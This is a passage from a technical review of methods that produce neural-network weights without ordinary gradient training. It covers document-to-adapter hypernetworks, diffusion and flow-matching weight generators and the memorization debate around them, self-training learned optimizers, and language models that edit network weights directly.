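Liu and colleagues tested SHINE on conversations about short web passages. The F1 score measures the overlap in words between an answer and the reference answer, and falls for both missing and superfluous words:

| Method | F1 | Preparation per document | Time to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 23.2 | none | 11.0 s |
| Document in the prompt | 69.4 | none | 14.2 s |
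| Adapter fine-tuned on the document | 33.0 | 29.3 s | 11.0 s |
| Adapter from SHINE | 55.6 | 0.3 s | 11.0 s |

SHINE closes about 70% of the gap between having no document and having it in the prompt. It also does much better than fine-tuning here, but the fine-tuned adapter was trained on only five conversations per document.

Doc-to-LoRA's results show how much the amount of data matters. Charakorn and colleagues compared it with context distillation on generated questions, and with an "oracle" that distils using the test question itself. The table gives each method's score as a percentage of the score with the document in the prompt:

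| Benchmark | Doc-to-LoRA | Distillation on generated questions | Distillation on the test question |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (100 short passages) | 87% | 65% | 99% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA (long) | 86% | 75% | 90% |
| MultiFieldQA (long) | 48% | 53% | 104% |
| QASPER (research papers) | 53% | 48% | 95% |

On SQuAD, raising the number of generated questions from 20 to 100 improved distillation from 51% to 65%, but distillation then took over ten minutes per passage. Doc-to-LoRA took less than a tenth of a second. Charakorn and colleagues expect distillation to outperform Doc-to-LoRA with hundreds or thousands of questions. The hypernetwork's advantage is therefore speed. It was trained in advance on tens of millions of questions, so a user with a new document doesn't have to generate any.

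The oracle shows that a rank-8 adapter can hold the answer to a given question, though it isn't a practical method because it needs to know the question in advance. Holding everything that someone might ask about is harder. When Charakorn and colleagues doubled the rank of the generated adapters to 16, their score on SQuAD rose from 81% to 90% of the score achieved with the prompt.

On some benchmarks SHINE scored higher than the same model with the document in its prompt, for example 60.2 against 48.7 on 2WikiMultihopQA. The higher scores may reflect the style of its answers rather than better retrieval of facts, because SHINE had trained on question answering, the prompted model had not, and F1 is higher for short answers in the expected style. Charakorn and colleagues found a clear case of this with an earlier system, Generative Adapter. Its F1 on SQuAD was 0.632, against 0.519 for a model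 with the passage in its prompt, but it recovered a smaller share of the reference answer, 0.643 against 0.919.

Doc-to-LoRA can also pass information between different models. Charakorn and colleagues trained a version on text alone, using the text part of a vision-language model as its encoder, and then gave the vision-language model photographs. Gemma-2-2B can't process images, but with the adapters generated from the photographs, it chose the correct label out of ten for 75% of them.

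Other systems generate adapters from a person's past writing or from criticism of an agent's mistakes. Augenstein and colleagues, mainly at Google, use a hypernetwork on a phone to generate an adapter from its owner's writing. Fine-tuning takes more memory than phones usually have free, but a hypernetwork needs only forward passes. They report that the adapted model's answers were at least as good as those from fine-tuning or from putting examples in the prompt. In *vSFT* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a supervising model explains why an agent failed, and a hypernetwork turns the explanation into a new adapter for the next attempt. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the success rate was 4.8% higher than with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, and 18.2% higher than with the explanations in the prompt. vSFT needed a tenth as many training attempts as GRPO.

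### Larger hypernetworks and larger target models

In *Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models*, Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov (2026) trained hypernetworks with 167 million to 2.8 billion parameters to generate rank-4 adapters. They used a large database of facts to build questions such as "What is the country of citizenship of Marie Curie?" Some questions required chaining up to four facts. For each training question, the hypernetwork received one relevant fact and usually three irrelevant ones.

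The loss fell smoothly as the systems grew. Doubling the width or depth of the hypernetwork lowered it by about 6%, while doubling the size of the target model lowered it by 14.5%, so enlarging the target model usually helps more. The smallest target, with 0.5 billion parameters, did worse than expected from this trend, perhaps because a model needs a minimum size to make use of generated adapters.

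Dhankhar and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve, loss = a·T^b with T for the target's size, to LoRA fine-tuning and full fine-tuning. The exponents are easier to compare as the reduction in loss from a tenfold increase in target size:

| Test questions | Hypernetwork | LoRA fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject areas from training | 41% | 44% | 44% |
| New subject areas | 35% | 29% | 34% |
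| New areas, reworded questions | 22% | 17% | 15% |
| New areas, multiple choice | 33% | 24% | 21% |

The hypernetwork gains slightly less from scale on familiar subjects and more on unfamiliar ones (philosophy, linguistics and civil engineering). Each curve is based on only four or five model sizes, up to 14 billion parameters.

The comparison may also favor the hypernetwork. Dhankhar and colleagues say that no method had access to the body of facts at test time, but they also describe their adapters as "conditioned on the injected facts at inference time". If the hypernetwork received the relevant fact with each test question, it had information that the fine-tuned models lacked, so its advantage on new subjects would be unsurprising.

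The hypernetworks were large too. In one of the largest experiments, a hypernetwork with about 2.5 billion parameters generated adapters for a target with 1.5 billion. In *Internalizer*, Devine, Ryan and colleagues (2026) reduce this burden by reusing one hypernetwork for many target models. At least 90% of its parameters form a shared trunk, and only thin input and output layers are specific to a target. They first trained the trunk with five small models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, then moved it to DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion. This second phase took about three days on 64 GPUs. The largest target in earlier work of this kind had 14 billion parameters.

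In a smaller test with 64-token passages, hypernetworks that started from the pretrained trunk predicted over 90% of tokens correctly after the move, while one trained from scratch on DeepSeek stayed below 75% in the same number of steps. The move worked even when the trunk was frozen and only the entrance and exit layers were trained. Much of what a hypernetwork learns about turning text into weights therefore seems to carry over from one target model to another.

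On unseen documents of up to 4,096 tokens, DeepSeek predicted 84.9% of tokens correctly with a generated adapter and 63.4% without one, so the adapter eliminated almost 60% of the errors. The prompt contained only the instruction to reproduce the document.

This measure, called teacher-forced accuracy, is more lenient than it may appear. At every position, the model receives the preceding true text and predicts only the next token, so one mistake doesn't lead to others. If errors fell at random, a model with 84.9% accuracy would get 20 tokens in a row right only about 4% of the time. Devine and colleagues did not test question answering, which they plan to train for next. Their result shows that a hypernetwork can put a large part of a document into the weights of a very large model, but it doesn't yet show that the model can use what was stored.

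### How generated adapters differ from fine-tuned ones

An adapter can be treated as one long list of numbers, and so as an arrow with a length and a direction. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Merger*, compared adapters for 500 SQuAD passages in this way. The cosine is 1 when two arrows point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles:

| Adapters | Target model | Average length | Average cosine between passages |
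|---|---|---|---|
| Doc-to-LoRA | Gemma-2-2B | 30.2 | 0.144 |
| Fine-tuned on the passage | Gemma-2-2B | 5.6 | 0.005 |
| Fine-tuned on questions and answers | Gemma-2-2B | 3.5 | 0.014 |
| SHINE | Qwen3-8B | 209.4 | 0.888 |
| Fine-tuned on the passage | Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 0.001 |
| Fine-tuned on questions and answers | Qwen3-8B | 6.1 | 0.025 |

Fine-tuned adapters for different passages have almost nothing in common, while the ones SHINE generates are nearly the same for every passage. Doc-to-LoRA's are in between. Generated adapters also change the target model's weights much more than fine-tuned ones do.

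Each adapter can be split into a part that all passages share and a part specific to its passage. If the specific parts are at right angles to each other and the adapters are equally long, the cosine between two adapters is the shared part's fraction of the squared length. For SHINE, that fraction is about 89%. The remaining 11% gives the specific part a length of about 70, eight times the length of an adapter fine-tuned on the passage. So the passage-specific part of SHINE's adapters is unusually large, not only the shared part.

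The shared part probably contains general adjustments, such as one for answering from the weights when the prompt contains no document, but Yang and colleagues did not test what it does. Some designs generate a shared part separately. The Internalizer, for example, generates one block that is the same for every document and adds it once, so the other blocks only need to encode the document's content. Zhong and colleagues also found that the variation between documents in CLIK's adapters is concentrated in a small portion of each adapter.

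These differences suggest a reason to train hypernetworks on the target model's loss rather than on a collection of fine-tuned adapters. If fine-tuned adapters for different documents point in unrelated directions, there may be little pattern for a hypernetwork to learn. The differences also matter for inspecting adapters, since methods developed on fine-tuned adapters may not work on generated ones.

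### Where generated adapters fail

Doc-to-LoRA can make a model worse at questions unrelated to the document. Charakorn and colleagues generated an adapter from the sentence "You are a useful assistant." and then asked ordinary SQuAD questions. The model scored 0.096, compared with 0.201 for the unmodified model with the same sentence in its prompt. An adapter generated from an unrelated book chapter lowered the score from 0.175 to 0.126. Context distillation caused no such damage. Every question in Doc-to-LoRA's training was about the document, so training did not penalize the hypernetwork for damaging other knowledge. Charakorn and colleagues suggest adding unrelated questions to the training data. *Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-based Continual Learning* (2026) provides a benchmark for a related problem, in which statements given to the hypernetwork conflict or must be combined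 to answer a question.

These hypernetworks also do worse on long documents. When Liu and colleagues surrounded SQuAD passages with irrelevant ones, SHINE's score fell from 63.6 to 37.5 at about 2,000 tokens, while the score with the text in the prompt only fell from 86.8 to 84.9. SHINE had been trained on texts of at most 1,150 tokens. Liu and colleagues then trained a long-document version on texts of up to 18,000 tokens, but it still scored only 32.7 on HotpotQA, compared with 55.9 with the document in the prompt and 27.0 with no document. The Internalizer fails more abruptly. On held-out documents like those in its training, its accuracy was barely above the unmodified model's at 8,192 tokens, and at 16,384 it was 25%, compared with 65% for the unmodified model.

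One result that seems to contradict this comes from a test of finding a known kind of fact in a long text, which is much easier than storing the whole text. Doc-to-LoRA learned to store a four-digit number hidden in up to 256 tokens of filler text, and then retrieved such numbers almost perfectly from texts of 40,000 tokens, five times what the target model can process at once. The hypernetwork only had to store one sentence of a familiar form, and the test question was the same one it had trained on.

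Combining adapters is also difficult. One approach is to generate an adapter for each document and add them together, as Doc-to-LoRA does with the chunks of a long document. Yang and colleagues found that doing this with ten unrelated SQuAD passages lowered the F1 score from 66.8 to 0.6 for Doc-to-LoRA and from 56.8 to 0.0 for SHINE. The adapters' geometry probably explains the drop, since adding ten adapters also adds their shared part ten times. Scaling the sum back to the length of one adapter raised the scores, but only to about 20.

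Yang and colleagues got better results by combining the documents earlier. Their Latent Merger is a small network that merges the hypernetwork's internal representations of the documents before the last stage turns them into weights. The table gives F1 scores on SQuAD when one adapter has to cover several passages:

| Passages per adapter | Doc-to-LoRA | SHINE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no merging) | 66.8 | 56.8 |
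| 2 | 50.7 | 50.2 |
| 5 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| 10 | 21.0 | 30.2 |

With ten passages, Doc-to-LoRA scores about as well on SQuAD as Gemma-2-2B does with no passage. The merged adapter still has rank 8, which may be too small for ten passages. Keeping the adapters separate avoids this problem, but then the system has to choose the right one for each question, and no single adapter is enough when a question involves several documents.

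## Diffusion and flow models that generate weights

Unlike most hypernetworks, a weight generator learns from examples of good weights, taken from the trained networks in its model zoo. This can only work if those networks have something in common. The adapters that Yang and colleagues fine-tuned on different passages pointed in almost unrelated directions, which is a reason to doubt that trained networks share enough for a generator to learn.

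### How a network becomes a training example

Most weight generators follow the same four steps:

1. Train many networks with the same architecture, and write out each one's weights as a long list of numbers.
2. Compress each list into a short code, since a list of 100 million numbers is too long to model directly.
3. Train a diffusion or flow model to turn random noise into codes like those of the zoo.
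4. To make a new network, draw fresh noise, turn it into a code, expand the code into a full list of weights and load them into the architecture.

Some systems compress the list of weights with an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one turns the list into a shorter code and the other rebuilds the list from that code. Others use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the zoo's networks differ most and describes each network by its position along them. A zoo of 100 networks has at most 99 such directions, however many weights each network has, so 99 numbers are enough to describe each one exactly. Decoding adds the zoo's networks together in different proportions, so a generator that uses PCA can only produce combinations of them.

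### The flow-matching loss

The first weight generators used diffusion, which learns to remove noise step by step. Several newer ones use flow matching, which moves noise towards data along straight lines. Each training example combines a code z₁ from the zoo, a random noise vector z₀ of the same length and a random time t between 0 and 1. The point on the line between them at time t is

z_t = (1 − t)·z₀ + t·z₁

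and the loss is

L(ψ) = E ‖ v(z_t, t, c; ψ) − (z₁ − z₀) ‖²

Here v is a network with weights ψ that predicts a velocity, c is an optional condition (such as a task description), and E is the average over random draws. The target z₁ − z₀ is the velocity that takes the noise to the code in one unit of time.

Suppose a code is a single number, the zoo's code is 4 and the noise is −1. The velocity is 5, and at t = 0.4 the point has reached 1. The loss therefore trains v to output 5 given position 1 and time 0.4. To generate a code, the system starts from new noise and takes, say, 50 steps, each one-fiftieth of the velocity v predicts.

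If the zoo holds several networks, lines to different codes can pass through the same point, and the loss is lowest when v outputs the average of their velocities. With codes at 4 and −4, a point that starts slightly to the right of zero ends at 4, and one that starts slightly to the left ends at −4. A generator that minimized this loss perfectly would therefore only reproduce the two networks in the zoo. New networks appear because the fit is imperfect. Image generators produce new pictures for the same reason, so the practical question is whether an imperfect fit to weights also produces useful networks.

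### Why the order of hidden units matters

A pixel has a fixed place in a picture, but the hidden units of a network can trade places without any effect on its output. Take a network with one input and two hidden units:

f(x) = a₁·max(0, w₁x) + a₂·max(0, w₂x)

With w₁ = 1, w₂ = −1 and both a's equal to 1, the first unit responds to positive inputs and the second to negative ones, and the network outputs the absolute value of x. If the units swap places, w₁ is −1 and w₂ is 1, but the output stays the same. Written as lists (w₁, w₂, a₁, a₂), the two networks are (1, −1, 1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1, 1). Their midpoint is (0, 0, 1, 1), a network that outputs 0 for every input.

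The units in a hidden layer of 10 can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders without changing the network's output, and training runs that start from different random weights generally end up with different orders. A generator that interpolates between such networks will produce useless blends. PCA has the same problem, because it doesn't separate real differences between networks from differences in the order of their units.

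The usual remedy is to align the zoo before training the generator. One network serves as the reference, and a program reorders the hidden units of every other network to match it. Git Re-Basin measures the match by multiplying corresponding weights and adding up the products. In the example, the swapped network scores −1 − 1 + 1 + 1 = 0 against the original, and 4 after its units are swapped back. TransFusion extends the idea to transformers, whose attention heads can also be reordered.

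Gupta, Biggs and colleagues (2026), in *DeepWeightFlow*, measured how much alignment helps. They trained flow models of different widths on aligned and unaligned zoos. The table gives the average accuracy of the generated networks, in percent, for the narrowest flow model (64 units per layer) and the widest (384 to 1,024 units):

| Target model | Narrow, aligned | Narrow, unaligned | Wide, aligned | Wide, unaligned |
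|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network for handwritten digits | 57.8 | 25.5 | 96.2 | 96.2 |
| Small vision transformer | 43.1 | 12.7 | 83.0 | 82.6 |
| ResNet-18 | 29.9 | 21.9 | 93.6 | 93.5 |

Alignment helps a small generator, but a large one hardly needs it. This may be because a large generator can learn each of the zoo's 100 networks separately, which would also mean that it isn't generalizing.

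### From G.pt to DeepWeightFlow

The first large attempt was G.pt, by Peebles, Radosavovic and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Learn with Generative Models of Neural Network Checkpoints*. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a network's weights at some point in training. They collected 23 million checkpoints from over 100,000 training runs on three simple tasks. The networks were tiny, with about 8,000 weights in the one for handwritten digits.

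Like a learned optimizer, G.pt takes in a network's current weights. It also takes in the current loss and the loss the user wants, and it outputs new weights meant to reach that loss. A single update from random starting weights did as well as thousands of steps of SGD or Adam, although both overtook it with enough steps. G.pt uses no gradients of the target model, so it can also aim for a low error rate, which has no useful gradient. Peebles and colleagues trained G.pt on randomly reordered copies of each network instead of aligning the zoo, and without these copies it could overfit badly. It had trouble reaching losses better than any in its zoo, and each version handled only one architecture, one task and one measure of success. The largest version had 858 million weights of its own.

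In *Neural Network Diffusion*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) moved to networks of ordinary size with a method they call p-diff. They trained a network to completion, continued for 300 more steps while changing only a chosen part of it, and saved that part after each step. An autoencoder compressed the 300 checkpoints into codes, which a diffusion model learned to generate. The chosen part was usually the last two normalization layers, which in a ResNet-18 hold about 2,000 of the 11 million weights. The rest of each generated network came from the original. Because of memory limits, p-diff could not generate whole networks with more than 81,000 weights.

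Recurrent diffusion removed that limit by cutting each layer into chunks labeled with their position. A recurrent network passes information from chunk to chunk, and a diffusion model generates the weights. *Recurrent Diffusion for Large-Scale Parameter Generation* (2025) reports generating all the weights for seven ImageNet architectures, which have 3 to 197 million weights each. Without the recurrent part, the method failed even on a small vision transformer. A generated network with 176.5 million weights scored 47.1 on labeling every pixel of an image, compared with 47.6 for the original. Another with 110.9 million weights scored 44.5 on object detection, slightly above the original's 43.6.

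DeepWeightFlow, by Gupta and colleagues, replaces diffusion with flow matching and a plain MLP. It typically learns from a zoo of 100 networks, each trained separately from its own random starting weights. The largest target is a BERT language model with 118 million weights that predicts review ratings, and the generated versions did as well as the originals. Gupta and colleagues report that training the generator takes minutes, compared with hours for recurrent diffusion. Some generated networks still need data, because their normalization layers store averages that have to be recomputed from training images.

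The table compares the systems on image classification. The p-diff figures are for the best of 300 original networks and the best of 200 generated ones. The G.pt figures come from later tests in *Generative Modeling of Weights* (Zeng, Yin and colleagues, 2025).

| System | Target model | Weights generated | Original accuracy | Generated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G.pt | Digit classifier (MNIST) | All 8,000 | 94.4% | 94.0% |
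| p-diff | ResNet-18 (CIFAR-100) | 2,000 of 11 million | 77.4% | 77.9% |
| Recurrent diffusion | ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10) | All 11 million | 95.3% | 95.1% |
| DeepWeightFlow | ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10) | All 11 million | 94.5% | 93.6% |

Between 2022 and 2026, the size of the generated networks grew more than ten-thousandfold, with little or no loss of accuracy. But a program that stored the model zoo and returned a random network from it would do equally well on this table.

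### Are generated networks copies?

Zeng and colleagues tested whether four generators do essentially that. Besides G.pt and p-diff, they examined Hyper-Representations, which generates small image classifiers, and HyperDiffusion, which generates small networks that each store the 3D shape of an airplane.

They first looked for the zoo network closest to each generated one, taking reordered units into account where necessary. The table gives the average distance in weight space, next to the average distance between a zoo network and its own nearest neighbor in the zoo:

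| Generator | Zoo network to nearest zoo network | Generated network to nearest zoo network |
|---|---|---|
| Hyper-Representations | 50.0 | 8.1 |
| G.pt | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| HyperDiffusion | 109.5 | 7.0 |
| p-diff | 0.3 | 5.4 |

In the first three rows, the generated networks are closer to those in the zoo than a newly trained network would be. The difference is largest for HyperDiffusion, whose generated airplanes were also nearly identical to ones in the zoo.

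P-diff is only an apparent exception, because the networks in its zoo come from consecutive steps of one training run and are almost identical to begin with. When Zeng and colleagues trained 20 networks from scratch on the same task, the average distance from each network to its nearest neighbor was 44.1. P-diff's zoo and everything it generated lie within a region that is small compared with that distance.

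Networks with similar weights can still behave differently, so the next test compared their mistakes. The measure, taken from the p-diff work, is the number of test images that both networks get wrong divided by the number that at least one gets wrong. If one network fails on images 1, 2 and 3 and the other on 2, 3 and 4, their similarity is 2/4, or 0.5. Zeng and colleagues also made comparison networks by adding random noise to zoo members. For G.pt and Hyper-Representations, these noisy copies were often at least as accurate as generated networks that differed from the zoo by the same amount. A similar comparison of airplane shapes showed no advantage for HyperDiffusion either.

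P-diff did beat the noisy copies, and Wang and colleagues took this as evidence that it wasn't memorizing. Zeng and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on p-diff, found a simpler explanation. The weights p-diff generates cluster around the zoo's averages, and averaging 16 randomly chosen checkpoints gave networks with about the same accuracy and novelty. Averaging checkpoints from one run often improves accuracy slightly, which would also explain how p-diff outperformed the checkpoints it was trained on.

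The usual methods for reducing memorization in image generators didn't help. Shorter training, larger or smaller generators, dropout and added noise either left the outputs about as close to the training networks as before or made them worse. Adding even one reordered copy of each network to HyperDiffusion's training data made it produce meaningless shapes. The size of the training set doesn't fully explain the problem, because an image generator trained on 2,749 pictures of flowers produced new flowers, while HyperDiffusion produced copies when trained on the same number of networks.

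The case is weaker for G.pt than for the others. Its generated networks agree with the nearest zoo network on 98.2% of test images, but zoo networks agree with their own nearest neighbors on 97.9%, so such an easy task left little room for a new network to behave differently.

DeepWeightFlow used zoos of separately trained networks partly in response to this criticism. Gupta and colleagues found that their generated digit classifiers were about as accurate as slightly noisy copies of zoo members, and about as different from the zoo. But when they compared the two groups' mistakes directly, they concluded that the generated networks were not just noisy copies. The generated networks could still be simple averages of several zoo members, which was the explanation for p-diff.

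Wang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Position*, argue for making weight generation a standard tool but accept much of the criticism. They write that most results match well-tuned optimization, and that a new generator should have to beat retrieving the nearest network in a model zoo, interpolating between aligned networks, and averaging several networks.

### Generating for a task outside the zoo

If all the networks in a zoo perform the same task, generating another may be of little use, even if it isn't a copy. A generator that could produce weights from a description of a new task would be more useful, and its results would be harder to fake by copying existing networks.

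In *Reimagining Parameter Space Exploration with Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Liu and Guan (2025) used generated weights to adapt classifiers to wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. Each camera has its own background, light and mix of animals, so a classifier benefits from adapting to each location. They fine-tuned LoRA adapters for ten locations, saved 300 checkpoints for each, and trained a diffusion model to generate adapters from a photograph of the empty background.

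At the ten familiar locations, the generated adapters came within three percentage points of the fine-tuned ones. At one of these locations, the generated adapter raised accuracy from 17% to almost 100%, though on only 41 test images. At five new locations, the generated adapters brought no benefit. The unadapted classifier averaged 86.6% there, and adapters from the three versions of the generator averaged 86.6%, 86.3% and 85.3%.

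The zoo contained 3,000 adapters but only ten locations, so the generator had ten examples of how a background relates to an adapter. This may be too few to learn any general rule. By comparison, the hypernetwork Text-to-LoRA learned from 479 datasets.

In the three versions, Zhang and colleagues started each location's adapter in the zoo from its own random point, from a random point shared by all locations, or from an adapter already fine-tuned on one location. They also blended background photographs of two locations to try to generate an adapter that works in both. This had some success only in the third version, where all the adapters were very similar. A shared starting point didn't help at new locations, however.

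### A zoo of 300 language models

*A Night at the LLM Zoo* (Biggs, Soro and colleagues, November 2026) combined a shared starting point with many more conditions. It is the best evidence so far that a weight generator can do more than copy. Its generator produces complete GPT-2 language models for mixtures of training data it has not seen.

They trained three zoos of 100 models each, with 51, 124 and 355 million weights per model. The training data came from five domains: educational web pages, Python code, mathematics, books and French text. In each zoo, 80 models were each trained on a different mixture of domains and the other 20 on a single domain, four models per domain, which makes 85 different mixtures. Models in the same zoo differed only in their mixture and random seed.

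PCA reduced each model to 50 numbers, and a flow model learned to generate these numbers given the mixture's five proportions. The flow model had only about 51,000 weights, so it trained in less than two minutes on an ordinary processor. Biggs and colleagues could therefore train a separate generator for each of the 85 mixtures, leaving that mixture out of the training data, and compare the generated models with the real one.

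They compared perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. If the real model has a perplexity of 20 on French text and the generated one has 21, the error is 5%. The table gives the error averaged over the five domains and all 85 mixtures:

| Source of the prediction | 51M | 124M | 355M |
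|---|---|---|---|
| Another real model trained on the same mixture | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| The real model, compressed to 50 numbers and decoded | 1.8% | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| Flow model | 4.1% | 4.2% | 5.1% |
| Real model with the nearest other mixture | 5.8% | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| Quadratic formula fitted to the mixtures | 6.5% | 7.3% | 7.9% |
| Blend of the five single-domain averages | 14.9% | 15.5% | 22.3% |

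The fourth row is the important comparison because it tests whether the generator only copies. A generator that only copies has to output a model from its training set, most naturally the one with the nearest mixture. Biggs and colleagues restricted this retrieval method to models that the generator could also have seen. The flow model had a lower average error than retrieval at every size, which suggests that it does more than copy. The argument has a small gap, since a copier could also beat retrieval by judging the similarity of mixtures better than their simple distance measure does.

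A more direct test for copying, based on distances between codes, didn't detect any either. But it used only four to nine real models at a time, and at 355 million weights its results suggested that the generator had underfitted its zoo in two of four cases.

The lead is also narrower than it looks from the averages. The flow model beat retrieval on 61 of the 85 mixtures at the two smaller sizes, but on only 43, about half, at 355 million weights. Most of its advantage at that size came from mixtures far from any other in the zoo, where there was nothing similar to retrieve.

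The generator failed on single-domain mixtures, with errors of 26% to 33%, about the same as retrieval. These mixtures lie at the edge of the range, so the generator has to extrapolate when one domain's models are removed. In real models, a larger share of one domain in the training data, such as mathematics, lowers perplexity on that domain. In generated models, this effect was on average only 42% to 54% as strong, even within the range.

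### The shared trunk and the shared code

Two features of the set-up make the task much easier than generating a language model from nothing.

The first is that all the models in a zoo share the first 85% of their training. Biggs and colleagues trained one model on a common stream of text, made 100 copies, and trained each copy on its own mixture for the remaining 15%. At 355 million weights, the models shared 46,021 of their 54,142 training steps. Without further training, the shared model was already within 11% to 13% of the real models' perplexities. The generator reduces that error to 4% or 5% by predicting the effects of the last part of training.

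The shared start also keeps the hidden units in the same order, so the zoo needs no alignment. Biggs and colleagues interpolated linearly between the weights of 120 pairs of models and never found a point where the loss rose above a straight line between the two models' losses. In such a zoo, blends of trained models tend to be decent models. The study leaves open whether the method would work for language models trained from separate random starting weights.

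Second, they fitted the PCA compression on all 100 models, including those they later held out. The flow model never saw the held-out codes, but decoding combines the weights of all the zoo's models, including the held-out one. This leak may matter little for a mixture surrounded by similar ones, because five directions contain 84% of the variation and many models help to determine them. Biggs and colleagues acknowledge the weakness. They report that models left out of the fit as well ended up much farther from the rest, and that they had no equally scalable method without this problem. A cleaner test would fit everything first and train the comparison models afterwards.

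It is also unclear how much the flow model improves on careful averaging. The blend in the table uses only the five single-domain averages, which are the most extreme models in the zoo. A weighted average of the few models with the nearest mixtures would be a stronger baseline, but Biggs and colleagues don't report one. It could do well at the smallest size, where they found that the midpoint between two models trained on different single domains or mixtures was better than both in 18 of 20 pairs. At 355 million weights, the midpoint was better than both in only 5 of 20.

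Even the largest of these models has only about one eight-hundredth as many weights as DeepSeek v4 Flash, for which the Internalizer generates adapters. Wang, Wang and Wang consider generating complete frontier models an open problem, and they don't think more computing power alone will solve it. The difficulties they name include the order of hidden units, dependencies between distant layers, and the variety of existing models, which differ in architecture, tokenizer, optimizer and data. Hugging Face hosts over a million public models, but they vary in all of these ways at once, while the GPT-2 models in each zoo were built to differ in only one.

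## What would count as replacing gradient descent

A weight generator computes no gradients when it produces a network, but gradient descent trained every network in its zoo. Whether such a system replaces gradient descent depends on which of three claims the word "replace" stands for:

| Claim | What it means | Learned trainers that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Learned rule | A network replaces the hand-written update formula but still needs the target model's gradient at every step | Learned optimizers |
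| Gradient-free production | The target model gets its weights without gradients, but gradients trained the system that produces them | Hypernetworks and weight generators |
| Gradient-free lineage | No gradients at any stage, including the making of the trainer and of its training data | None of those described so far |

A lineage is a chain of models in which each helps train the next. Distillation teachers, reward models and DiscoRL's meta-network satisfy none of the three claims, because a hand-designed optimizer still turns the target model's gradients into updates.

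Systems that fit the same claim can replace very different amounts of gradient descent. Celo2 uses a learned update rule, but replacing its learned part with ordinary momentum hardly changed its results on a GPT-2-sized model. DeepWeightFlow, by Gupta and colleagues, generates complete networks, while a hypernetwork usually generates a small adapter for a model that gradient descent has already trained. *Program-as-Weights* (2026) similarly uses a compiler network with 4 billion weights to turn a written specification into a small component for an interpreter network with 0.6 billion.

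Evolution strategies make the word "gradient" ambiguous, since they estimate a slope from loss values without backpropagation. Whether such estimates count as gradients doesn't matter for the learned optimizers described earlier, because the target models in their meta-training still use backpropagation even when ES or PES trains the optimizer.

### Learned optimizers that train themselves

A learned optimizer is a neural network, so another learned optimizer can train it. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues tried this in *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020) with an optimizer they had meta-trained on about 6,000 small tasks. For the meta-training, they used evolution strategies to estimate the meta-gradient and Adam to update the optimizer's weights φ from that estimate.

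The experiment replaced only Adam. Metz and colleagues used their finished optimizer to update the φ of new, randomly initialized optimizers. Over 10,000 updates, these improved about as quickly as they did with a well-tuned Adam. None of the 6,000 meta-training tasks resembled training an optimizer, so the finished optimizer had meta-generalized to a new kind of task. Results got worse beyond 10,000 updates. Inner loops in the original meta-training were 10,000 steps long, so this looks like the usual failure on runs longer than those seen in meta-training.

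Metz and colleagues compare the result to a compiler that can compile its own source code. Such a compiler needs another program to compile it the first time. Adam filled that role here by training the optimizer that then trained the others. People also chose the tasks, the meta-objective and when to stop.

A 2021 follow-up by Metz, Freeman and colleagues, *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, did not use Adam, even at the start. A population of untrained optimizers trained itself, slowly at first and then faster as its members improved. A one-parameter example shows why this can work and why it needs outside help.

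Let the optimizer's only parameter be p, which it uses as a learning rate. Its task is to start a weight w at 0 and reduce ½(w − 1)² in a single step. The gradient at 0 is −1, so the step takes w to p and leaves a loss of ½(1 − p)². The slope of this loss with respect to p is −(1 − p). If the optimizer applies its own rule to itself, the result is

p_new = p − p × [−(1 − p)] = p(2 − p)

The best value is p = 1, which solves the task exactly. Starting from 0.01, p rises to 0.0199 after one update, about 0.28 after five and 0.994 after nine. Progress speeds up because a better optimizer is also better at improving itself. But an optimizer that starts at −0.01 moves uphill, both on the task and when updating itself. Nothing within the loop corrects this, and p reaches about −162 after nine updates.

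Metz, Freeman and colleagues used a form of population-based training to keep the good optimizers and drop the bad ones. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard version, in which many networks train in parallel and the program regularly compares their performance. The program replaces the weights and settings of a poorly performing network with those of a better one, then changes the copied settings at random. In the example above, a copy of the optimizer at 0.01 would soon replace the one at −0.01.

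So a hand-written selection rule replaced the hand-written optimizer, and it ranks the members by a measure that people chose. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) describes selection as greedy because it favors whatever performs best now, which can lead to worse results later in training. Truncated meta-training has a similar bias towards quick gains.

Both experiments support the learned-rule claim, and the 2021 one does so without any hand-designed optimizer. Neither produces target models without gradients.

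### Language models that write weights

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2 November 2026) describes a different kind of learned trainer. The researchers, at MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, gave the weights of small networks to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose language model, and asked it what the networks did, how to repair them, or what weights a new network should have. They call this weight-space programming.

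This approach differs from a hypernetwork because nobody trained Astra, the trainer, specifically for this task. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) contrasts the approach with Schmidhuber's 1992 design, in which gradient descent trains one network specifically to output the weights of another. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, draws the same contrast with weight generators.

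The clearest repair was to a policy that controlled a car in Kinetix, a physics game. The car had to back up before jumping a ramp, but the policy, a network with 171,664 weights, drove it straight into the ramp, where it stalled. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026), a review of the original experiments, reports that the policy failed in all 256 episodes. Astra received the weights as text and changed about 6,000 of them (3.5%) in a single answer, without running the network or any code. The car then succeeded in all 1,024 test episodes.

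The result is well measured, but as Maier points out, it covers only one edit on one task. Kundu obtained similar results with another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, and two networks of about 5,000 weights each. A policy for driving a car up a hill went from 0% to 100% success, and one that had left a lunar lander hovering went from 0% to 85.6%.

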